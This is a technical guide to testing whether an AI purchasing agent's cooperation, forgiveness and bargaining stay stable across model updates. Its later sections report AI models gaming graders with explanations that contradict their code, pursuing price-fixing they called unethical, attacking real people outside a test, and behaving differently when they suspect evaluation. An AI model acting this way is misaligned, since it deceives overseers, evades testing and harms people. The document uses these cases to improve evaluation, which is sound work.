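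*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) similarly distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract. A soft constraint allows a deviation of up to δ, or a larger one if the agent recovers within k turns. Soft constraints suit lapses such as a curt email that the agent corrects two messages later. But they apply within one session, whereas a tolerance margin applies to a rate across many sessions. An agent could therefore satisfy every soft constraint in every negotiation and still forgive half as often as its predecessor.

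Some fixed requirements don't have to depend on the model. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks constraints by how strongly a program enforces them. The weakest are "prompt-only", stated to the model but never verified. Constraints that code checks are stronger, and those that limit what the model can do are stronger still. A spending limit built into the ordering system will hold after any model update, while one written into the buying policy depends on the new model interpreting the policy as the old one did. Honesty about stock is harder to enforce. A program can compare the figures in an outgoing email with the warehouse records, but it will miss a misleading hint that contains no figure, so this requirement still needs testing.

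### Why the baseline has to be a profile

For behaviour in the second group, the operator needs a record of the approved version, and an average cooperation rate won't do. Let r be the agent's reciprocation rate, f its forgiveness rate, and q the share of its partners' previous moves that were cooperative. The agent's cooperation rate after the first round is then

c = q × r + (1 − q) × f

In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner cooperated (its reciprocation rate) and 4.5% of the time after a partner defected (its forgiveness rate). An agent with these rates would cooperate 0.76 × 92.8 + 0.24 × 4.5 = 71.6% of the time if 76% of its partners' previous moves were cooperative, but only 48.7% of the time if half were. An operator who recorded the old version in a calm period and the new one during a shortage could therefore see cooperation fall by 23 percentage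 points and roll back the update, even though neither rate had changed.

The reverse mistake is also possible. An agent with 80% reciprocation and 45% forgiveness would also cooperate 71.6% of the time with the first set of partners, although it forgives ten times as often. To avoid both mistakes, the operator can give the two versions the same scripted partners or use the same q for both in the formula.

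Over a long relationship, q also depends on the agent's own behaviour, because its partners respond to it. If two players both have the 92.8% and 4.5% profile, react only to each other's last move, and begin by cooperating, each cooperates about 58% of the time by the tenth round. The rate then continues to fall towards f / (1 − r + f), or 38%. If both had a forgiveness rate of 9%, the long-run level would be 56%. A difference of a few points in forgiveness can therefore matter a great deal to a long-standing supplier, even though a short test would barely detect it.

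Real models react to their own last move as well as their partner's. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often models cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and calls these rates a strategic fingerprint. In matches between models, OpenAI's model cooperated 99.6% of the time after both sides had cooperated, but only 32.3% of the time after it had defected against a cooperating partner. The reciprocation rate pools these two situations, so it would fall if the model began to defect more often for any reason, even if its response to each situation stayed the same.

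*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) uses the same four rates to separate reciprocity, the response to the partner's last move, from persistence, the tendency to repeat one's own. The study's agents depended more on their own past moves than on their partners'. The two tendencies look identical while both sides keep cooperating, so the record has to contain both sides' moves and some rounds in which those moves differed.

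The first move needs its own entry because conditional rates don't cover it. If one of two tit-for-tat players opens with a defection, they take turns exploiting each other and earn 25 points each over ten rounds instead of 30, even though neither has changed how it reciprocates or forgives. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in at least 99% of first rounds in Affonso's games, and Gemini 3 Pro in 86.9%. The last round also needs its own entry because the agent may drop its usual response once its partner can no longer retaliate.

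Bargaining has to be measured separately too. Affonso found no link between how often models cooperated and how large a share they demanded in negotiation, so a stable cooperation rate does not guarantee stable offers. The profile should therefore include the offers an agent makes and the offers it refuses, along with the size of each refused offer. Otherwise, an agent that refused more offers because suppliers offered less that month would appear to have become more selective.

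### Negative flips

Researchers who study model updates have a standard way to find harm that an average conceals. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. Their negative flip rate, for N test cases, is

NFR = (cases where old is right and new is wrong) / N

In image classification, every picture has a correct label. In one experiment, two training runs of the same network differed only in their random starting values. Both versions reached 78.3% accuracy but disagreed on 10.4% of the pictures.

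*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in early open language models. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2, yet 10.27% of the questions were negative flips, meaning that Llama 1 answered them correctly and Llama 2 did not.

Researchers calculate the negative flip rate with different denominators, which matters to anyone borrowing a threshold. Yan and colleagues divide by all cases, as do Echterhoff and colleagues. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide only by the cases the old model got right, which would turn the 10.27% into 14.1%. The two rates differ more when the old model was weak. When Echterhoff and colleagues replaced Phi 1 with Phi 1.5, two small Microsoft models, 2.01% of all the problems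 in a school mathematics test were negative flips. But Phi 1 had solved only 3.41% of the problems, so the new model failed on 59% of those the old one had solved. Yan and colleagues also define a relative rate, which divides by the flips expected if the two models' errors were unrelated.

MUSCLE reduced negative flips by up to 40% by training a small add-on that pulled the new model towards the old model's answers wherever the new model was wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues doubt that an old model as weak as Phi 1 is worth copying, and most operators who rent a model through an API could not train the add-on. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reports that Xie and colleagues trained models with the negative flip rate limited to zero or a chosen constant. This is the closest thing to a tolerance margin in this literature.

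Predicting the flips would save operators a lot of testing. Sheng and Lu tried to do so for updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the best predictor was the new model's confidence in its answer. On code and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often. No signal worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, but only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Their signals require access to a model's internal probabilities, which hosted services often don't provide, and the fallback stops working once the provider retires the old version, so operators still have to run the scenarios.

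### Comparing choices instead of answers

Negative flips can be counted only where there is a right answer, and most social choices have none. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for evaluating deployed AI systems, offers a drift statistic that doesn't require one. It is the share of requests for which two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or passing the request to a person. Because a change may be an improvement, the paper treats it as a reason to inspect the request rather than as a failure.

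If an agent waives a claim half the time, half of all paired runs of that same agent will differ, so here too the operator should compare rates over many runs. The figures in this invented example are the percentages of runs in which the purchasing agent waives its claim.

| Scenario | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| First short delivery, reported by the supplier | 80 | 50 |
| First short delivery, not reported | 50 | 50 |
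| Third short delivery in a quarter | 20 | 50 |

The average is 50% for both versions, but the new version ignores the supplier's conduct. It is harsher on the honest supplier and softer on the repeat offender, and both changes are bad for the factory. Someone who looked only for lost cooperation would miss the softer treatment of the repeat offender.

Echterhoff and colleagues also count a change from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. Suppliers adapt to an agent in the same way. If the old agent always contested invoices that lacked a delivery note, they will have learned to attach one. A new agent with a different quirk would make them adapt again, even if it were no more demanding.

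### Contracts and release gates

Expectations about an agent's behaviour are of little use in a dispute about an update unless the operator wrote them down beforehand. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) proposes a behaviour contract, a versioned document that states what an agent must do, what it must not do and when it must hand a decision to a person. Each rule has a permanent number, so old test results still refer to the same rule. Each contract also has a named owner on the business side. Song treats a migration forced by a provider as a release that must pass the same checks as a change the operator chose.

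In Song's method, a test case passes only if all k repeated runs pass. A safety rule requires every case to pass, while a quality rule requires at least 95%. Requiring all k runs to pass is strict, since an agent that behaves acceptably in 95% of runs will pass eight in a row only 66% of the time. This suits a rule about honesty over stock, but it can't measure forgiveness, because neither waiving nor contesting a claim is a failed run. A contract for social behaviour therefore needs rates and margins as well as passes. Song supports the method with argument and constructed examples, and does not compare it with other ways of testing.

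Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, apply the idea to model updates by grouping tests by risk. Each group has its own threshold, so a gain in one area can't offset a loss in another, and any missed threshold blocks the update until someone has reviewed it. In their example of a coding assistant, code that queries a database must pass more than 95% of its tests, output in a fixed format must comply every time, and there must be no security violations.

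Chishti and colleagues ran a small trial, entering 25 programming prompts by hand into the web interface for seven Claude models, with three to five runs of each. Database and login code stayed mostly stable between models, while formatted output changed more. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one test the next day, which they read as a possible unannounced change. With so few runs, it could equally be chance. None of the prompts involved dealing with another party. They describe their thresholds as intuitive, so the trial shows that a team can build such gates but not what thresholds to use.

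### A specification for the purchasing agent

The table below applies these ideas to the purchasing agent, using invented figures. F marks a fixed requirement, M a behaviour to keep within a margin, and W a wanted change. "Gain" is the difference between the most the factory would pay and the least the supplier could accept.

| Rule | Behaviour | Approved version | New version passes with |
|---|---|---|---|
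| F1 | States a stock level or rival quote that the records contradict | 2 of 400 runs | None |
| F2 | Reveals one supplier's prices to another | None | None |
| M1 | Shares an accurate forecast when a new supplier first asks | 80% | 70–90% |
| M2 | Concedes something after the supplier has just conceded | 90% | 85–95% |
| M3 | Waives the claim for a first short delivery that the supplier reported | 80% | 75–90% |
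| M4 | Contests more borderline claims on a contract's last order than on earlier ones | 5 points more | At most 10 points more |
| M5 | Share of the gain that its first offer leaves the supplier | 40% | 35–45% |
| M6 | Refuses a price that leaves the factory a quarter of the gain | 70% | 60–80% |
| M7 | Price gap between suppliers that differ only in name | 0.3% | At most 1% |
| M8 | Passes a dispute to a human buyer | 8% | 4–12% |
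| W1 | Waives the claim for a third short delivery in a quarter | 20% | At most 10% |

The approved version itself fails F1, which is a reason to repair that version rather than relax the rule. M8 is based on Song's warning that an agent can pass its safety tests by handing every difficult case to a person.

A margin should reflect the harm a change would do. Suppose suppliers report 200 first short deliveries a year and the average claim is worth €400. If the agent waived 90% of these claims instead of 80%, the factory would give up another 20 claims, or €8,000. The harm from greater strictness is harder to estimate in euros, because strictness discourages suppliers from reporting problems, and one missed warning could stop a production line. M3 therefore allows the waiver rate to rise by ten points but fall by only five. The number of runs needed to show that the true rate lies within this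 range is a separate, statistical question.

The operator should measure each update against the specification as well as the previous version. Five updates could each cut the supplier's share in M5 by four points, within a five-point margin each time, and together reduce it from 40% to 20%.

### Who sets the margins

The factory is the agent's principal, the party it acts for, and would like a lower M5, while its suppliers would like a higher one. Even inside the factory, a purchasing manager with a savings target may welcome a stricter agent, but the production planner has to deal with the late deliveries, so the planner should have a say in M3.

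Abbas and colleagues argue that such limits should "not be set by the operator alone", because looser limits make more systems look acceptable, which benefits the operator. They suggest involving regulators, independent outsiders or the people who bear the risk, and at a minimum publishing the limits with reasons. Their argument covers AI systems in general, including clinical ones, and is only partly convincing for purchasing. A supplier can bargain, raise its prices or stop selling to the factory, while a patient who gets bad advice may have no such recourse. Publishing M6 would also show every supplier how hard it could push.

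It makes sense to divide the specification into public and private parts. Suppliers have a legitimate interest in F1, F2 and M7, which concern honesty, confidentiality and even treatment, and the factory loses little by publishing them. It can keep its bargaining margins private, as human buyers do, but it should still count the effects on suppliers when it sets those margins. Abbas and colleagues point out that a payment that only moves money from one party to another should not be counted as a loss at face value, and the same logic applies to gains. If a stricter agent collects an extra €8,000 in claims, the factory gains €8,000 and its suppliers lose the same amount. The time spent arguing is a further loss.

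Whoever sets the margins should do so before seeing the new version's results. Song forbids any automated process that improves an agent from changing the scoring criteria, and an engineer who must finish the update before the old model is retired needs the same restriction.

Abbas and colleagues also want limits to hold for each affected group, not only on average. Suppose the new version waives 85% of first claims against the factory's eighteen larger suppliers but only 30% against two small workshops. If each supplier counts equally, the average is 79.5%, which is well within M3. But the two workshops, which can least afford the claims, have lost most of the leniency they relied on.

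## Building the test scenarios

Each rule in the purchasing agent's specification needs probes, which are test scenarios designed to reveal a disposition. An operator can start with plain games, then present the same incentives in everyday work tasks, and then replay recorded cases with the agent's real instructions and tools. The operator also needs matched pairs to check whether the agent treats similar suppliers alike.

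### Plain games with scripted partners

In a plain game, the prompt contains the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far, and the model replies with its next move. The partner is a short program that follows a known strategy. Affonso wrote 13 such partners for the prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and one that moved at random. The tester records both sides' moves in every round, and from these can calculate the reciprocation and forgiveness rates and list the first and last rounds separately.

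Both versions of the agent have to face the same partners, and scripted partners suit this better than language models. Ou and colleagues had each chatbot play both sides of the trust game. In a test built that way, an update would replace both the sender and the receiver, so a fall in the amount returned could come from either. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, gave every agent the same partner, GPT-4.1 mini with a fixed prompt. That is better, but unlike a scripted partner, the model can still vary from run to run, and the operator loses it when OpenAI retires it.

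Neutral names for the moves are a common precaution, but they don't remove position bias. A model that always picks the option listed first in the prompt will score 100% on cooperation if the cooperative move always comes first, and 0% if it always comes second. Affonso therefore drew the labels for each trial from six pairs of letters and shuffled the order of the options in every round. With shuffling, the same model scores about 50%, and a tester can detect the bias by splitting the results by position.

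In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) called cooperation "blue" and defection "yellow", and always listed blue first. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, chose blue in every round. It may have been cooperating, or it may have preferred the label "blue" or the first option.

The test record must also state which label means cooperation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) describes Option A as defection. In its main payoff table, however, A is the cooperative move if the numbers are gains, which is how the paper treats them. A would be defection only if the numbers were penalties. If a test suite swapped the labels this way, a cooperation rate of 70% would be reported as 30%.

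A plain game leaves out most of the purchasing agent's work. The agent has no email to interpret, and the prompt states the payoff for every outcome. The prompt usually also states how many rounds remain, but a supplier relationship often has no fixed end. Some relationships last for a single order, and models may not treat these as people do. In the human experiment that Gao and Raffo used for comparison, people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Phi Mini, a small Microsoft model, cooperated less with a fixed partner (28.0%) than with changing partners (50.0%). The test suite therefore needs both regular and one-off partners.

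### Why partners must sometimes err

Suppose the approved agent plays tit-for-tat and an update makes it play grim trigger. The scripted partner plays tit-for-tat. Both versions cooperate in all ten rounds, and each player earns 30 points, so the test shows no change.

The partner now defects once by accident in round 3, as a supplier might ship too few items because of a counting error. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

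| Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | 26 |
| Old agent (tit-for-tat) | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | 26 |
| Partner | C | C | D | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | 17 |
| New agent (grim trigger) | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | 17 |

The old agent retaliates in round 4, the partner copies that in round 5, and the two take turns defecting until the end. The new agent also retaliates in round 4 but never cooperates again, so both players defect from round 5 onwards.

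The forgiveness rate is 0% in both games, so it would not reveal the change. The versions first differ in round 5, when the old agent returns the partner's cooperation and the new one does not. After that the partner stops cooperating with the new agent, so the game directly shows only once how grim trigger responds to a partner that has resumed cooperating.

A partner with fixed moves provides more. If it defects in round 3 and cooperates in all the other rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates after all eight of the partner's cooperative moves that have a next round. Grim trigger cooperates after only two of them, so its reciprocation rate is 25%.

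Points are misleading in this second test because a fixed partner never retaliates, so grim trigger earns 41 and tit-for-tat 29. The tester should score the agent's moves here and use the responsive partner to estimate how many points the agent would lose from the change.

Random errors are an inefficient way to test how an agent responds to a partner's mistake. Huynh and colleagues generated examples of standard strategies with a 5% chance of error on each move. At that rate, a partner would make no mistakes in about 60% of ten-round games. It is more efficient to choose the round of the error, vary it between games and use the same schedule for both versions. An error in round 9 or 10 comes too late to show whether the agent resumes cooperation.

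### The same incentives written as work

The game becomes a disputed invoice if each point is worth €1,000. Every month some castings arrive damaged, and nobody can tell whether the packing or the transport was at fault. The factory and the supplier each tell a mediator, without seeing the other's answer, whether they will share the cost or dispute it. If both share, each saves €3,000 compared with the worst outcome. If only one disputes, it saves €5,000 and the other saves nothing. If both dispute, each saves €1,000 because of the cost of arguing.

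The agent learns these amounts from the contract and earlier settlements. It replies by email and enters its decision in a copy of the ordering system. The tester scores the decision, not the tone of the email.

Other workplace scenarios need no payoff table. For example, a supplier announces that its seals will be five days late, the contract allows a penalty of up to €1,000, and the buying policy lets the agent decide how much to charge. The tester varies whether the supplier gave warning and whether it has been late before, and records the penalty the agent chooses.

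In negotiations, the tester also needs to score the steps that led to the deal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that its language-model agents achieved 62% of the available surplus and people 59%, but that they traded in importantly different ways. An updated purchasing agent could reach the same price as before but after three times as many refusals, which its suppliers would notice.

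Longer scenarios leave more room for misunderstanding. Ou and colleagues quizzed the chatbots on the rules before the game and corrected any wrong answers. In a regression test, the quiz belongs in a separate session because it could reveal the purpose of the scenario. Correcting the answers could also hide a real difference between versions. The tester can also change the amounts so that sharing the cost pays more than disputing it, whatever the supplier does. An agent that still disputes the cost has probably misread the contract.

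*When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a paper on tests of trading agents, warns that a simulated environment partly creates the behaviour that researchers attribute to the agent. If every supplier who apologises in the tests is honest, an agent that forgives anyone who apologises will appear to judge character well. The suite should therefore include some apologies that the supplier's record contradicts.

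### Wording, stakes, language and persona

Small changes to a scenario can alter the result as much as an update does. *When Guardrails Look Effective* cites research in which seemingly innocuous changes in wording affected collusion between pricing agents. Perrault and Wilder's result for "continuation" and "fork" is another reason not to rely on one phrasing. An operator can write five versions of each scenario with identical facts and run all five on both models. If the new model waives more claims under every wording, the change is more likely to carry over to real suppliers than if it waives more under three and fewer under two.

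Scaling the payoffs in a game can change a model's behaviour even when it doesn't change which move pays more. Huynh and colleagues multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, and cooperation varied with the stakes in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. The direction of this effect is less certain, because of the confusion over which option was cooperative. A suite for the purchasing agent should include claims of €50 and €5,000 if the agent's real claims cover that range.

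Huynh and colleagues also ran their games in English and Vietnamese and found that language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. Leon and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Proverbio and others in which English prompts produced more cooperation than Arabic or Mandarin ones. These results come from older models, but if some suppliers write in Vietnamese, an English-only test suite could miss a regression that affects only those suppliers.

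Leon and colleagues gave four small open models personas, which are short descriptions of a character to play. Each model played 20 characters, such as a trusting student and a man who retaliates if betrayed, in a game with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Trusting and principled characters cooperated most consistently, while analytical ones were more likely to exploit their partner. However, only two characters were analytical, and the researchers ran only one session for each combination of model, character and main temperature setting, 160 in total.

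Phi4 and Ministral 3 cooperated consistently, while the two Gemma models used a wider range of strategies. An update could therefore change how strongly an agent acts on an instruction such as "negotiate firmly". Running the plain games with and without the purchasing agent's standing instructions would help to distinguish this from a change in the model's own tendencies.

### Replays of recorded cases

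A replay starts with a recorded exchange between the agent and a supplier. The operator removes everything after one of the supplier's messages and has the new model write the next reply, using the agent's real instructions and tools. The tester scores what the agent would do, such as waive the claim, share the forecast or offer a certain price.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this method at OpenAI to predict how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Replays correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the real rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For the types of misbehaviour that allowed a direct comparison, replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult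 prompts.

Replays helped less when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, replays gave better estimates in 11 of 20 categories than assuming the previous model's rate, but were no better on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and replays did better in eight of those.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of cheating called calculator hacking. Replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the users' requests were the same, any difference from the live rate pointed to the replay set-up, such as tools that behaved differently. Most of the largest errors had this cause. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

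Replaying every case with both models is useful for the purchasing agent too. If the operator instead compares the new model's replays with the old model's live record, a fault in the replay set-up will look like an effect of the update.

Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. If a supplier's email dates from June but the ordering system shows December's stock levels, the agent may reasonably refuse an order it should have accepted in June. The operator needs a snapshot of the records from June or a simulated system that gives consistent answers. Williams and colleagues found simulated tools promising even for complex tasks. The replay also has to intercept outgoing emails and orders.

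A replay usually ends after one reply, because the supplier's next recorded message responds to the old agent's reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in predicting misbehaviour in chats when they simulated further turns. That result may not apply to purchasing, where reciprocity develops over several orders. The recorded history also contains the old agent's replies, which can influence the new model. It may stay lenient after five lenient replies but be stricter with a supplier it has not dealt with before, so the sample should include the start of supplier relationships.

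Recorded cases cover only what happened under the old agent. If few suppliers delivered short three times in a quarter, replays will barely test the rule for repeat offenders, so the operator will need written scenarios for it.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two cases with the same facts but different counterparties. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) defines bias as systematic differences between groups that are "not justified by clinically or operationally relevant factors". Its example is a clinical research assistant that gives large academic centres more complete guidance than small community sites.

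For the purchasing agent, the tester can copy a short-delivery case and change only the supplier's name. Other pairs differ only in the supplier's size, its country, or whether a person or an AI agent writes its emails. Anything else that would justify different treatment must be the same in both cases. For example, a small workshop may take longer to replace missing parts, so both emails should promise the same replacement date. The tester runs the two cases in separate sessions so that the agent never sees them together.

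Consider these invented results for 200 pairs, each with a large and a small supplier.

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Agent waives both claims | 120 |
| Agent waives neither claim | 40 |
| Agent waives only the large supplier's claim | 30 |
| Agent waives only the small supplier's claim | 10 |

The agent waived 75% of the large suppliers' claims and 65% of the small suppliers' claims. Outcomes differed in 40 pairs. In 30 of these the agent waived only the large supplier's claim, and in 10 only the small supplier's. The evidence of uneven treatment is this imbalance, not the total of 40, because some pairs will differ by chance. Some pairs should have identical suppliers, to show how uneven a split chance alone can produce. The operator then compares the gap between large and small suppliers in the old version with the gap in the new one.

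When suppliers appear together in a list of quotes, the tester also has to swap their positions, because the shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested favoured certain positions. A name can suggest a country, a language and a company's size at once, so each group needs more than one name to represent it.

Matched pairs also miss unfairness that builds up over time. If the agent contests more of a small supplier's early deliveries, that supplier will soon have a worse record. The agent will then look fair when tested on a pair of suppliers with the same record, although it helped to make the real records different.

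### Scoring by a second model

A program can read a price or a waived claim from the ordering system, but it can't reliably tell whether an email hints at stock that doesn't exist or makes a refusal sound like a threat. People can, but they are slow, so testers often give the job to a second language model, called a judge, with written scoring instructions.

Leon and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B to label the emotions and topics in their players' conversations. The emotions were mostly neutral or happy and explained little about the players' choices, while talk of friendship tended to accompany cooperation. Gemma 3 12B was also one of the players, so it labelled some of its own text. A tester who wants an independent judge should use a model that isn't one of the players.

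Before relying on a judge, the operator should have people score a sample of replies from both versions without knowing which version wrote each one. The operator must then compare the judge's scores with theirs separately for each version. Suppose both versions concede in half of their emails, and the judge recognises 95% of those concessions. It also mistakes 5% of the old version's refusals for concessions, but 25% of the new version's, because the new version refuses more politely. The measured concession rate will rise from 50% to 60% even though the agent concedes no more often than before.

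People can make the same mistake if they read only what the agent wrote. In tests described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a grader marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's work as cheating. The model's explanations made these verdicts look like grader errors, but closer inspection showed that the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the model's code. Someone checking the purchasing agent's honesty about stock therefore needs the warehouse records as well as the emails.

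The judge must stay the same while the agent changes. Williams and colleagues fixed the grading instructions before release and used the same procedure afterwards. Zhu and colleagues' comparison showed that the choice of judge can change the result considerably, so replacing the agent's model and the judge together could hide a regression or make one appear where there is none. If the provider retires the judge, the operator can have the old and new judges score the same stored replies before changing the agent.

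### Do games and self-descriptions predict conduct?

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) examines what we can infer from a model's behaviour in an economic game, a question raised by Horton's 2023 research. Even for people, the answer depends on how the game is set up. Leon and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which personality predicted choices in the prisoner's dilemma only when the players had real incentives.

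There is little direct evidence that a model's choices in games predict how it will handle suppliers. Affonso notes that researchers still have to test whether the dispositions models show in games carry over to natural-language dealings with real economic stakes. In the closest comparison, by Zúñiga Bolívar, the same update could look safer in an abstract game and riskier when a story disguised it. An operator who tested only the abstract game could therefore have got the direction of the change wrong.

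Plain games are still useful as a warning that is easy to run and repeat, particularly for responses to past behaviour that a single replay can't show. But a decision to release should rest mainly on work scenarios and replays. An operator can check whether behaviour in the games matches behaviour in the replays by running both on several available models. If the models that forgive most in the games also waive the most claims in the replays, the operator can give the games more weight.

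Asking a model how forgiving it is would take even less work, but its stated judgements can be a poor guide to its conduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned test. In simulated versions of the incident, the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other providers.

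*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a report by the testing company Andon Labs, describes another mismatch, this time in a simulated business. Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it. Neither case involves forgiving a supplier, but both are good reasons to score what the purchasing agent does instead of asking it what it would do.

### When a model suspects a test

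A model's behaviour can also depend on whether it thinks the situation is real. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These were safety tests, and considering the possibility doesn't mean the model concluded that it was being tested. But a supplier scenario with invented company names and round numbers could prompt the same suspicion. The problem also occurs in Chinese models. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on one measure of evaluation awareness.

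A change in suspicion can look like a change in disposition. Suppose two versions both waive 60% of claims that they believe are real and 90% when they suspect a test. If the old version suspects a test in 20% of runs, its measured rate is

0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66%

If the new version suspects a test in 80% of runs, its measured rate is 84%. The operator sees a rise of 18 percentage points from the old version's 66%, although both versions would treat real suppliers the same way. Suspicion can also hide a regression. A new version that suspects a test half the time and waives only 42% of real claims would also score 66%.

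Peralice's experiment suggests that describing a task as part of a benchmark can change the apparent improvement between model versions. On one task that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%, a difference of 23 percentage points. When the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates were 53% and 7%, a difference of 46 points. Peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days and calls the results tentative.

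How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it suspects a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Forkast, a news site, reports that stated awareness also fell between two OpenAI models, from 43% of samples for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer OpenAI model may have suspected tests less often, or it may have mentioned its suspicions less often.

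Anthropic looks inside the model for signs that suspicion influenced a choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found these signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. An operator that rents a model through an API usually can't make this measurement.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured did. A wrong description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. *A Model Organism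 for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of tests altered its behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In Andon Labs' simulation, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real.

Even experts with close access to the models disagree about particular cases. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5 but disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested.

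An operator can measure how much a suite's results depend on the model suspecting a test by rerunning some scenarios with an added line. The line could say only that the case is a test, or it could say that the case tests how buyers treat honest suppliers. If the new version reacts to these lines more than the old one does, the difference between their scores without them is less trustworthy. Telling the model that the case is real is not a good way to remove its suspicion. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models told they were in deployment still gave a 15% to 55% probability of being in an evaluation.

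Replays help because they contain real suppliers and disputes, with untidy details that invented cases lack. Williams and colleagues found that models mentioned being tested about as often in replays as in live use, and far less than in traditional tests. The purchasing agent's operator can make the same comparison if it can read the model's reasoning. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses real tasks to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. Suspicion caused by a supplier's strange request belongs in a realistic test because it may also arise in live use, unlike suspicion caused by a fake ordering system.

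An agent may still be able to recognise a replay, for instance if the ordering system contains records from after the supplier's email. Similar rates of stated suspicion don't rule out differences in awareness. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer compares its safety tests with live traffic, cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts.

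The operator shouldn't simply discard runs in which the agent mentions a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows it believes the situation is simulated. A purchasing agent that lies about its stock in a scenario it considers fake has broken the honesty rule. If it tells the truth there, the operator still needs to check how it behaves in scenarios it believes are real.

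## Telling a real change from chance

When the operator runs the scenarios on both versions, the two sets of rates will almost never match exactly. If the purchasing agent waived 60 of 100 claims before an update and 54 of 100 after it, the new model may be stricter, but an agent whose true rate stayed at 60% would show a fall of at least six claims by chance about one time in five.

### Why identical agents get different scores

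Most of the variation comes from the model's random choice of words, but the provider's computers add a little. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change how the computer rounds its arithmetic. So the same request can get slightly different word probabilities at different times of day. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these shifts matter for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but are negligible near 0 and 1. They are therefore most likely to affect close decisions, such as whether to waive a borderline claim.

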